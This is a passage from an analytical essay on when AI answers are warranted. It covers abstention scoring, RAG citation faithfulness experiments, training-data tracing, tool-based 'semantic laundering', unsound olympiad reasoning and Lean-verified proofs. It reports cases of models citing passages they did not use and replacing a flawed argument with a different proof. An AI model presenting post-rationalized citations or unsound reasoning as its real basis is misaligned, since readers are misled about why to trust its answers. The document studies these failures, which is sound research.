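which is positive only if p is greater than t. So a model does best by answering when it is more than t sure and abstaining otherwise.

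With a threshold of t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, compared with +0.6 under ordinary scoring. If t is 0, there is no penalty and the rule is the same as ordinary scoring. The threshold can also reflect how much harm an error would do, so that a model answers pub quiz questions more freely than a question about a drug dose.

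Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such scoring because they think a few separate tests for false answers won't outweigh the many that reward guessing. Sadi and colleagues think their five models behaved as this argument predicts, but they didn't vary how the models were trained or scored, so they can't show that scoring caused the behavior. Their own scoring also penalized abstention by accident, because both raters marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. The raters agreed so closely that the usual check on raters didn't reveal the mistake. A later audit reclassified 247 requests and refusals as abstentions.

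The threshold rule helps only if a model's confidence is a reliable guide to whether it is right. If a model is 95% sure of the false story about Einstein and mathematics, it will still answer, as it would under ordinary scoring, and lose 3 points. Training on such penalties might eventually lower its confidence in popular false stories, but only if the people who write the answer key don't believe those stories themselves.

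### When a calibrated guess comes true

Suppose a model is asked when a bridge opened and answers "Probably 1932, about 60% sure." It is right 60% of the time when it says this, and the bridge did open in 1932. If the threshold for answering was 0.75, the model should have abstained, because such guesses score −0.6 on average. But this guess was right, so it gets 1 point, the same as a model that knew the date.

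The output makes two claims, which can differ in warrant. The claim that 1932 is about 60% likely may be well warranted, if the number reflects how strongly the training texts support that year. The claim that the bridge opened in 1932 has only modest support, and it gains no more by turning out to be true. Few people would call it knowledge, since they deny that Suzy knows her lottery ticket has lost, even though the chance that it has lost is far higher than 60%. The answer is also unsafe, because the model could easily have given another year. If the model had left out "about 60% sure", the date would have had the same support, but the reader would have mistaken a guess for a fact.

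How the model arrived at its 60% matters too. A model that attaches "60%" to every answer, because that is its average accuracy, may be just as calibrated on this group of answers as one whose confidence depends on the question. But the first model's 60% isn't a response to the evidence about the bridge. To tell the two models apart, one could ask each about a bridge that thousands of texts describe and another that hardly any mention, and see whether the stated confidence changes.

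## Sources cited and sources used

Chatbots that search the web usually give links rather than a confidence score, so readers can check the answer. But a link also suggests the model took its answer from the linked page, which can be false even when the page agrees with the answer.

### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if

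- the document is one of those retrieved for the model,
- it supports the statement, and
- it had a causal influence on the statement.

In the bridge example, the model recalls the date and cites a page for it. The citation is correct because the page supports 1932. But if the model would have written 1932 even if the page had given 1935, the citation isn't faithful. A reader who clicks on the link will find 1932 and have no reason to suspect that the model didn't rely on the page.

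Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The model answers from its parametric memory, then searches for a document that seems to support the answer. In their example, a model has memorized that Berlin is the capital of Germany and has two documents in its prompt, one stating this and another praising Berlin's night-life. If it only searches for the word "Berlin", it may cite either one. A reader can see that citing the night-life document is a mistake, but a citation to the other document looks exactly like a faithful one.

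Some systems write the whole answer before searching for pages to cite. Wallat and colleagues consider such citations unfaithful by design. That seems right if the system keeps any page that agrees and ignores the rest. But a system that corrects its answer when a page disagrees is more like a newspaper's fact-checker. She didn't supply the date in an article, but she would have corrected a wrong one, so her source affected what the newspaper printed.

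Changing the year on the page is a better test of whether the model used the page than removing it. If the year on the page is 1932 and the model also learned that year in training, the answer will stay the same without the page, even if the model had used it. Changing the year makes the page and the training lead to different answers.

### Replacing a value in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on six open-weight models.

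1. A model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them by number.
2. A program finds a value, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It replaces the value with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
3. The model answers the question again. If it gives the false value, the answer counts as coming from the passages. If it repeats the original value, the answer counts as coming from memory.

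The program discards cases where the answer contains neither value, and cases where the question contains the original value. The results below are for 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions.

| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Passage answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% (1 of 6) | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
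| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters. The four larger models cited sources for their answers from memory about as often as for their other answers, so a citation is weak evidence of where an answer came from. For example, when the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the correct year, 1037, and cited two of those passages.

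The same model followed edited passages that dated the first iPhone to 1967. This answer is faithful to its source, but it is not a good response to the evidence, since a model trained on facts about iPhones has strong evidence against such a passage. Qwen2.5-14B did better in about a quarter of its cases, where it reported the false value, gave the one it had learned in training and noted that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages.

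The rates depend on how far the program moves the value. Abbas and colleagues tried three distances on two of the models for values that were years. The second column shows those distances applied to the bridge.

| Change to the year | A bridge page might say | Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | Qwen2.5-14B, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 1935 | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 1960 | 8.2% | 13.3% |
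| 120 to 200 years | 1782 | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects 1782 is showing good judgment, and it may have read the page carefully. Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring resistance to implausible evidence, and they regard the smallest change as the closest to what they want to know. The rate also depends on other details of the test. In an earlier version, the program left the titles unedited, so a model could read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this and discarding questions that contained the value reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

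The other 84% to 99% of answers did not necessarily come only from the passages, either. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages in 220 of the 425 cases checked. In 191 of those 220, it still switched to the false value when the passages changed. Before the edit, its memory and the passages agreed, and either would have been enough for the answer. There is still good reason to call the citations in those 191 cases faithful, because changing the passages changed the answer.

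### Why checking the source doesn't help

Developers often check citations with an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether a passage implies a claim. Abbas and colleagues tested whether low support would identify the memory answers. For the six models, the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Three other entailment models were not reliably better.

They attribute this to the model answering from memory and picking a citation that agrees with its answer. This explanation is convincing for ordinary retrieval. A page that gives 1932 supports the answer "1932", so even a perfect checker would approve the citation, whether or not the model used the page.

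But it doesn't explain the result of this test, because the program had removed the original value from every passage. None of the 35 memory answers from Qwen2.5-7B cited a passage that contained the value in the answer. A good checker should have detected the contradiction, yet the entailment model, given only the cited passages, scored the memory answers higher on average than the others (0.329 versus 0.214). So the chance-level scores show that these checkers are weak, and the argument about agreement is the reason to think that better ones would also fail on ordinary pages.

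The most informative signals compared the model's probabilities for the value with and without the passages. The best ones had an average AUROC of 0.79, but they mostly detect whether the model already knew the value. Among the answers that Qwen2.5-7B could have given unaided, the AUROC for one such signal fell to 0.65. At best, 45% of the answers flagged this way came from memory, so most warnings based on these flags would be wrong.

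### Planting words in another passage

Replacing a value tests where an answer came from. To test what determines a citation, one can copy words from the answer into a different passage and check whether the citation moves there.

Wallat and colleagues did this with Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They took short phrases from its answers, added them to the end of other documents, and asked the questions again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random one, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

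Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control. In one case, they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from an article about him. They then appended "Heath Ledger plays the", four words from the answer, to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

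The control is the same prompt without the planted words. Subtracting the two rates gives the share of citations that the planting caused:

P(cites the altered passage | words planted) − P(cites it | words not planted)

The main version of the test alters a passage that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt. Because the model always picks the most likely token, it then gives its original answer, so the control rate is zero. In another version, the words go into a passage that belongs to an unrelated question. Without the planted words, the models cited such passages in 17 of 7,625 cases.

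The control mattered most when the researchers added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. Because they chose only passages that were already cited, the control rate for any citation of the passage was 100%. The rates of 79% to 90% with the added words therefore don't show that the words attracted citations.

| Question set | Source of the passages | Caused by planting in a retrieved, uncited passage | Caused by planting in an unrelated passage |
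|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9% | 2.1% |

On NQ and HAGRID, four words moved about one citation in seven. Khan and Bhuyan can't say why the rate is much lower for RAGTruth, which has different passages and longer answers.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another way to read these results. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the words of the answer, so citing it could count as following instructions. This defense is weak in the Batman case, because "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't say what he plays, and the passage about him does. But they haven't checked by hand how often the defense works.

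A citation that moves also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model might have read the name in the passage about Ledger and then attached the wrong number. This is one reason the rates from the planting test can't be compared directly with those from *Cited but Unused*.

### Training on correct answers

Developers now train search agents by rewarding them for correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this also makes citations more faithful, using three agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B. Across the four question sets, the agents' rates on the main test differed from the original model's by −1.6 to +4.3 percentage points. The only statistically significant change was for the worse. On RAGTruth, the agent R-Search cited the altered passage for 5.9% of claims, up from 2.9% for the original model.

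The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points. On NQ, a drop that large would have halved the rate of misplaced citations, so the researchers could have missed a reduction of a quarter. They also gave every model the same five passages and didn't let the agents search, although the agents had learned to do so. One of them, Search-R1, replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions. The result is therefore evidence against a large benefit from training under these conditions, but it doesn't show whether the agents cite better when they choose their own sources.

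A plausible reason why training of this kind wouldn't help is that an agent that finds the right answer but attaches the wrong citation still gets the full reward for its answer. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their test during training and penalizing the agent whenever its citation follows the planted words.

### What drives a citation inside a model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that determine whether it adds a citation. They gave it a short document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and asked for the capital of Uganda. In a second version, the document was irrelevant. The instructions told the model to cite the document only if it had used it. After the answer, the model therefore had to choose between an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a period.

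The method, activation patching, copies the numbers the model computes at one point in one run into the same point in the other run. If copying from the run with the relevant document makes the model more likely to produce the bracket, that part of the model contributes to the citation.

Copying the model's internal numbers for the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss infer that an early layer processes the name in the document and passes on a signal that the same name appears in the question. Later layers combine this with other signals. Disrupting a single component in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but no component could produce a citation alone.

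Citing depends heavily on matching names, so a model might cite a page about Berlin's nightlife for a claim about Germany's capital. The model's internal state at the answer word was not among the strongest influences on citing. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components that favor citing, multiplying their output by 1.2, they restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers.

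This suggests that the model produces its citations partly separately from its answers. But van Dort and Heuss studied one model, mostly with a single short document, and didn't identify the components that produce the answer. Those components could still overlap with the ones that produce the citations.

### Small open models and frontier systems

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 with fewer than 15 billion parameters. They show that a model can cite a page it didn't use. Checking whether the page supports the answer won't reveal this, whatever the model's size. Researchers need open weights to inspect or change a model's internal states.

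The percentages can't be reliably extrapolated to a much larger model that has had extensive training in using search tools. Within the Qwen family, the share of memory answers tended to rise with size, which might suggest that frontier systems are worse, but training matters as well, since Llama-3.1-8B had almost twice the rate of the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B. Objections to the edited passages changed sharply over a small range of sizes. They were almost absent below 14 billion parameters and then appeared in a quarter of cases. Testers could measure such a model's rates directly, because replacing a value requires control over the passages but no access to the weights.

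How often a frontier model could answer from memory depends on the questions. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents and reports how six frontier models did on the questions without the documents. They answered 11.2% correctly on average, ranging from 9.1% (Claude Haiku) to 15.2% (GPT-5). The paper attributes about 3 points of this average to lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, and about 8 points to memorized facts.

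When a model can answer a question without the documents, citing the right page doesn't show that it used that page. For most other questions, a correct answer probably came from the documents. Testers who want to know whether a system can read its sources should therefore prefer questions it can't answer without them.

One can also remove the memory. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained small models on texts in which a program had replaced most names with labels such as "PERSON184". These models answered factual questions at close to chance level without supporting text, but did better than ordinary models of the same size when given retrieved passages. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 44.9 on NQ, compared with 35.7 for its ordinary counterpart. When such a model correctly names a person, the name very probably came from the passage,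 although the model could still cite the wrong passage. If the search fails, it can hardly answer such questions at all.

### When the source is forgotten

When a model answers from memory but cites a source it didn't use, the answer still has whatever warrant the recall gives it. The strength of that warrant depends partly on where the model learned the answer. Philosophers have discussed the same problem for people who forget their sources.

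Goldman held that a belief can stay justified after the believer forgets its source. In his example, Sally read in a good newspaper's science section that broccoli is healthy, and she still believes it but has forgotten where she read it. Goldman used this case against internalism, the view that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer.

An internalist can reply that Sally still has some evidence, since she seems to remember the fact and knows that her memory is usually good. Goldman therefore considers a version in which she read the claim in a disreputable tabloid and has again forgotten the source. Her present state of mind could be the same, but the belief seems unjustified because of its origin. Some internalists accept that she is justified in both versions but say she has knowledge only in the first.

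Suppose two language models answer "1932" from memory. One learned the date from encyclopedias and newspaper archives, and the other from hundreds of copies of an unreliable website that happened to get this date right. If Goldman is right, the first answer can be well warranted and the second isn't, and adding the same link to both answers doesn't change that.

Sally could judge the newspaper when she read it, but pre-training adjusts a model's weights to predict a careful encyclopedia and a careless forum in the same way, unless the developers select or weight the texts. Repetition helps only if the texts are reasonably independent, because a thousand copies of one almanac provide little more evidence than one copy. So the warrant of a remembered answer depends on the accuracy of the training texts, on whether someone corrected their mistakes (the inherited constraint Reynolds describes),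 and on how well training preserved the texts' content.

An unfaithful citation can make the reader trust an answer for the wrong reason. If a chatbot names a city's mayor and links to the city's website, the reader will assume that the name is current. If the name came from the chatbot's memory and the mayor has changed, the page won't support it, but she will notice only if she clicks the link.

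### Tracing an answer to its training texts

If the warrant of a remembered answer depends on the training texts, it would be useful to find them. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that traces a model's output back to trillions of training tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes its steps:

1. Split the output into tokens.
2. For each token that starts a word, use an index to find the longest sequence from that point on that also appears word for word in the training texts.
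3. Adjust the ends of these sequences so that they don't break up words.
4. Discard any sequence that lies within a longer one.

In an example about the singer Celine Dion, the matches include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and a passage about her victory in the 1988 Eurovision Song Contest. A match shows that the words were in the training texts, but not that the matching text led the model to produce them. Many other texts may have stated the same fact in other words.

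OLMoTrace can also miss a source that differs only slightly from the output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which researchers renamed variables in code, and each new name interrupted the match. For stretches of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, although it did better on stretches of 7 tokens.

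Influence functions try to measure cause rather than wording. They estimate how a model's predictions would change if its developers had left out a particular training text and trained it again. For a training text z and an output q, the formula is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. The gradient ∇L describes how the loss changes as each weight changes. If the gradients for z and q point in similar directions, training on z also tends to make q more probable. H, which describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights, corrects this comparison. H is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

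Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations by retraining small models. They trained one model on Wikipedia and identified the facts it had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, and those that mentioned only one unless that name was too common, and trained a second model on the rest.

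The first model had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia mentioned often enough to be included. The second model failed on 261 of these but still got about three in five right, although the researchers had tried to remove every sentence that connected the two names. Their filter may have missed some wordings, and the test gave the model a list of candidate answers, so it could sometimes succeed from general associations. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work that also found models recalling facts without any matching sentence.

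The researchers used the 261 facts to test the influence scores. According to the most consistent approximation, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences for each fact mentioned both names, while 66% mentioned just one. No method raised the share with both names above 26%. Some high-ranking entries were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers note that sentences with one name are much more common and may really have helped, by making that name a more likely answer. They trained each model only once, and larger models may differ. But they cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which texts supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

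An answer may often have no single source. If thousands of training texts state that the bridge opened in 1932, leaving out any one of them would barely change the answer. Even a perfectly accurate influence function could give each text a tiny score, though together they explain the answer.

A less ambitious search may be enough to judge warrant. In the earlier example about the granite on the bridge's pylons, a hypothetical model was right about 90% of the rare facts that its training texts mentioned and 20% of those they didn't. Searching the texts for "Moruya" near the name of the bridge would show which rate applies, though not which text the model learned the answer from. This requires access to the training texts, which developers of commercial models generally don't provide.

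### Passing generated text through a tool

An AI agent can also obtain a source by asking another model. Suppose it answers "1932" from memory, then calls a tool named "history_expert", which replies "1932". If the tool is another language model, the agent now has a tool result to cite, but neither model has looked anything up.

In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Oleg Romanchuk and Roman Bondar argue that this step adds no warrant. They define a claim's warrant by the observations behind it and the rules of inference that connect them to the claim. A step can increase warrant only by adding a new observation or a rule that someone has independently validated, such as a mathematical derivation. They accordingly sort tools into three classes:

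- observers, such as sensors and database queries, whose results can count as observations
- computations, such as sorting or filtering, which only transform existing observations
- generators, such as language models, whose results can't count as observations.

Romanchuk and Bondar's main argument concerns agent software that doesn't distinguish these classes. They assume that the software treats the agent's own claims and tool results as the same kind of thing, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets claims from language models affect how firmly the agent asserts something. Under these assumptions, the second model's "1932" counts as an observation supporting the first model's "1932", so one generated claim certifies another. They conclude that a better model wouldn't solve the problem, and that using one model to judge another is unsound unless the software tracks which claims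 are generated.

Sending a sentence through a tool doesn't make it better supported. If a second model is an exact copy of the first and always gives the same answer, its agreement adds no support. Labeling the result as a model's claim is an easy way to avoid mistaking it for further support.

Another model's answer can still be evidence. Suppose two models each get 80% of bridge dates right, their errors are independent, and each error is equally likely to be any of ten wrong years. They will both give the right year 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and the same wrong year 0.4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 10). So when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time (0.64 ÷ 0.644). Real models learn from many of the same texts and share many errors, so the true gain would be smaller, by an amount testers can measure.

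Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that the second model has added neither an observation nor a validated rule. On their definition, it therefore adds no warrant, because the quality of whatever generates a claim can't give the claim warrant. A reliabilist would disagree, since on that view a claim gets its warrant from a process with a good record. The definition also seems too strict because it would deny warrant to Sally's belief about broccoli, which she can no longer connect to any observation. Romanchuk and Bondar have a stronger case for their more modest principle that generating text doesn't automatically preserve the warrant of its inputs. An agent therefore needs some reason to trust the second model, such as its record on similar questions.

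Their three classes also don't quite fit web search, the tool behind most citations. An agent that finds a page about the bridge has observed the page, not the bridge. If another model wrote the page from memory, the agent can cite it correctly and even faithfully, but its answer will be no better supported than that model's memory.

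## Correct answers with unsound reasoning

When no source answers a question, a model has to work out the answer, and readers can check its steps. Reasoning is sound if its steps are right and together establish the answer.

Suppose a model has to find the number of regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of five points on its edge, and no three lines cross at the same place inside it. The model counts the regions for one, two, three and four points and gets 1, 2, 4 and 8. It assumes that the number keeps doubling and answers 16, which is correct. But the small cases only suggest the doubling, and six points give 31 regions, not 32.

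A sound solution explains where the regions come from. The circle starts as one region. Each new line adds one region, plus one more for every line it crosses. Any four points produce exactly one crossing, so for n points

regions = 1 + lines + crossings = 1 + n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24

Five points give 1 + 10 + 5 = 16 regions, and six give 1 + 15 + 15 = 31. The model that used doubling had some evidence for its answer, since four cases fit the pattern. But the answer is unsafe in Pritchard and Williamson's sense, because the same method easily leads to a false answer to a similar question, such as 32 regions for six points.

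### The olympiad study

Models from early 2025 often reached correct answers by unsound reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions by two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems with checkable answers. The problems came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenMathReasoning, a data set that includes high-school olympiad problems.

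Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning, with access to the official solutions. They accepted a solution as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. They also sorted the faults into types, such as circular arguments, mishandled inequalities and "solution by guess", which includes extending a pattern from a few examples. Three different experts reviewed each judgment in turn.

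| | China, preliminary | IMO | OpenMathReasoning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 59 | 31 | 56 | 146 |
| Correct answers | 52 (88.1%) | 13 (41.9%) | 52 (92.9%) | 117 (80.1%) |
| Correct and soundly argued | 28 (47.5%) | 0 | 30 (53.6%) | 58 (39.7%) |
| Sound share of correct answers | 53.8% | 0% | 57.7% | 49.6% |
| Correct answers among unsound solutions | 24 of 31 | 13 of 31 | 22 of 26 | 59 of 88 |

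The last row, which is derived from the others, shows that the models got the right answer two times in three even when their reasoning was unsound. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning here.

All 13 correct answers to IMO problems came with unsound reasoning. One likely reason is that many IMO problems ask for every number or function with some property. These are often easy to find, and the hard part is proving that there are no others. A model that finds them and skips the proof still gives the right answer.

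Under the study's strict standard, a single unjustified step made a whole solution unsound. Some of the 59 solutions may have had gaps that a good student could fill, so the study doesn't show that half of the correct answers were guesses. Guo and colleagues blame training that rewards only the final answer, but both models were trained that way, so comparing them can't test that explanation. They also warn that 57.7% of a sample of OpenMathReasoning solutions contain flaws, but their table gives the same figure as the share of correct answers with *sound* reasoning, so one of the two is probably wrong.

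### Proofs by later models

The best models now do much better on contest problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the July 2025 IMO. Former IMO medalists gave its written proofs 35 of 42 points. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, with official certification.

Human judges reviewed the grades that automated graders had given to models' proofs for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports final scores of 95% for GPT-5.4 and 47% for Claude Opus 4.6. The judges found GPT-5.4's proofs easier to follow than the other models'.

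Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO, according to the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system for running AI agents. The organizers released the problems after the training cutoff of every model tested. A complete proof earned 7 points, and a proof missing any essential step earned 0. A different AI model audited each proof, and three former IMO medalists then reviewed the audits. The weaker models did not solve Problem 3 in any of 18 runs.

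None of these tests repeats the one by Guo and colleagues. They asked the models for proofs, and a model may argue more carefully when its proof is graded. Even so, a model can't get full marks under AutoFyn's rule by extending patterns from small cases. The 49.6% figure therefore describes two models from early 2025 and shouldn't be applied to the best ones of 2026. But the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 is a reason not to assume that any given recent model argues soundly.

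### Verdicts that a model can guess

It is much easier to guess whether someone else's proof is correct than to guess a whole proof yourself. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) designed a task that requires both a verdict and a justification. The task is part of ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in simple logical notation that a program can mark.

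The task has 200 proofs made of equations. For example, given the rules f(x) = g(x) and g(a) = b, a proof could go from f(a) to g(a) by the first rule, then to b by the second. About half the proofs contain one planted error, either a wrong expression or a reference to the wrong rule. If the model accepts a proof, it has to show which part of the expression the rule replaced at each step. If it rejects one, it has to locate the error.

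Requiring a justification removes most of the credit for lucky verdicts on whether a proof is correct. Someone tossing a coin would get about half the verdicts right, but if she correctly guesses that a five-step proof is faulty and then picks a step at random, she will find the error only one time in five. She would almost never produce a full justification for a correct proof by chance. Arkoudas and Batzoglou find that the difficulty of this proof-checking task, the easiest of their three on equations, depends on how much detail they demand.

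Lucky verdicts also occur when one model judges another's answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers read the reasoning behind several judge models' verdicts. They called 30% to 75% of a weak Qwen judge's correct rejections "lucky", depending on the debate format, meaning that the judge had rejected a wrong answer without doing the work that would justify rejecting it.

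A model can score much higher on giving answers than on writing proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly got 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a contest with numerical answers, but Arkoudas and Batzoglou measured its score at only 6% on one of their proof-writing tasks. The problems were different, so the need for a proof doesn't explain the whole gap. Notation errors can also lower proof scores. On proofs in an especially spare logical system, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 55% to 71% when the checking program repaired small slips such as unbalanced parentheses.

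Models also write steps that they would reject elsewhere. Arkoudas and Batzoglou had nine models write 300 proofs each, then asked each model about its own steps one at a time. If f is the share of a model's proofs that contain at least one step it rejects in isolation, its "epistemic stability" is

1 − ln(1 + 5f) / ln 6

GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 0.62, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of two models with the lowest, 0.27. Solving for f gives about 20% of proofs for GPT-5.2 and 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In these proofs, the model could recognize a bad step but didn't do so while writing the proof. The paper treats the score itself as a probability, which would make GPT-5.2's share nearly 40%, but that doesn't fit the paper's formula. Asking the model about each step separately could catch some of these errors before anyone relies on the result.

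### What a proof checker verifies

In a formal proof, the theorem and every step are written in a precise language that a computer can check. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from axioms and earlier results. It also lets people mark unfinished parts with the word "sorry", so a complete proof must contain no "sorry" and add no new axioms. If Lean accepts such a proof, there is very little doubt that the formal statement follows from the axioms.

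But the formal statement may not match the intended claim. For example, Lean's main mathematical library defines 1/0 as 0, so that division always gives a result. One can therefore prove in Lean that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, by taking x = 0, although no such number exists in ordinary mathematics. The proof has no gaps, but it would be wrong to report it as a discovery about ordinary division. Lean can't detect this mistake, so someone has to compare the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, with what was meant.

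A formal proof can also leave a written proof of the same theorem unchecked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem and a bad proof of it. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. Both steps are false, because the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1) and x − 1 is negative when x is less than 1.

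When the model was asked to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization. Lean confirmed the theorem, but the original argument was still wrong. Bastounis and colleagues explain that a model in this situation keeps revising its formal version until Lean accepts it. Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem, so a model that starts with a wrong argument has to replace it to succeed.

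They found similar mismatches in a much more important case. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and released a paper and a Lean proof. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while its closest counterpart in Lean needs five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate has a different form and proof in Lean.

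Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, people have good reason to believe the theorem, but mathematicians who want to rely on the paper's intermediate results still have to check them.

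### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that they came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI says it produced most of the results with one fixed procedure. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

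Two theorems in this collection can therefore have very different support, even if the same model wrote about both with equal confidence. If one has a Lean proof and someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the theorem, there is little left to doubt. If the other has no Lean proof, a reader has to rely on the written argument, the model's general reliability at writing proofs, and whatever checks OpenAI made.

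OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, which cites Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research. Lean would have rejected a formal version of the argument with the sign error. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the manuscripts, but this figure doesn't estimate the error rate because it includes only serious errors found within a day.

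The number of problems attempted matters too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model correctly solves 350 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but false proof for 1% of the rest. If its developers publish everything that looks convincing, about 37 of the 387 published results will be wrong, or almost one in ten. If they publish only results with a Lean proof, they will exclude the false proofs but could still publish a misstated theorem.

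Independent checks have so far covered only parts of the release. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about those without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his specialty, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These expert impressions of particular papers don't provide an error rate for the collection.

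Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI had already published a smaller set of ten solutions, credited to its Astra model, each with a Lean proof that contained no "sorry", the placeholder for an unproved step. Formalizing hundreds of results can take far more work than writing the papers. Epoch AI gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalized.

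### Proofs found by blind search

Suppose a program generates random strings of Lean code and submits each one to the checker. After a very long time, Lean accepts a string as a proof of some theorem, and the program outputs that the theorem is true. The program had no method for constructing a proof and found this one by chance. Is its output warranted?

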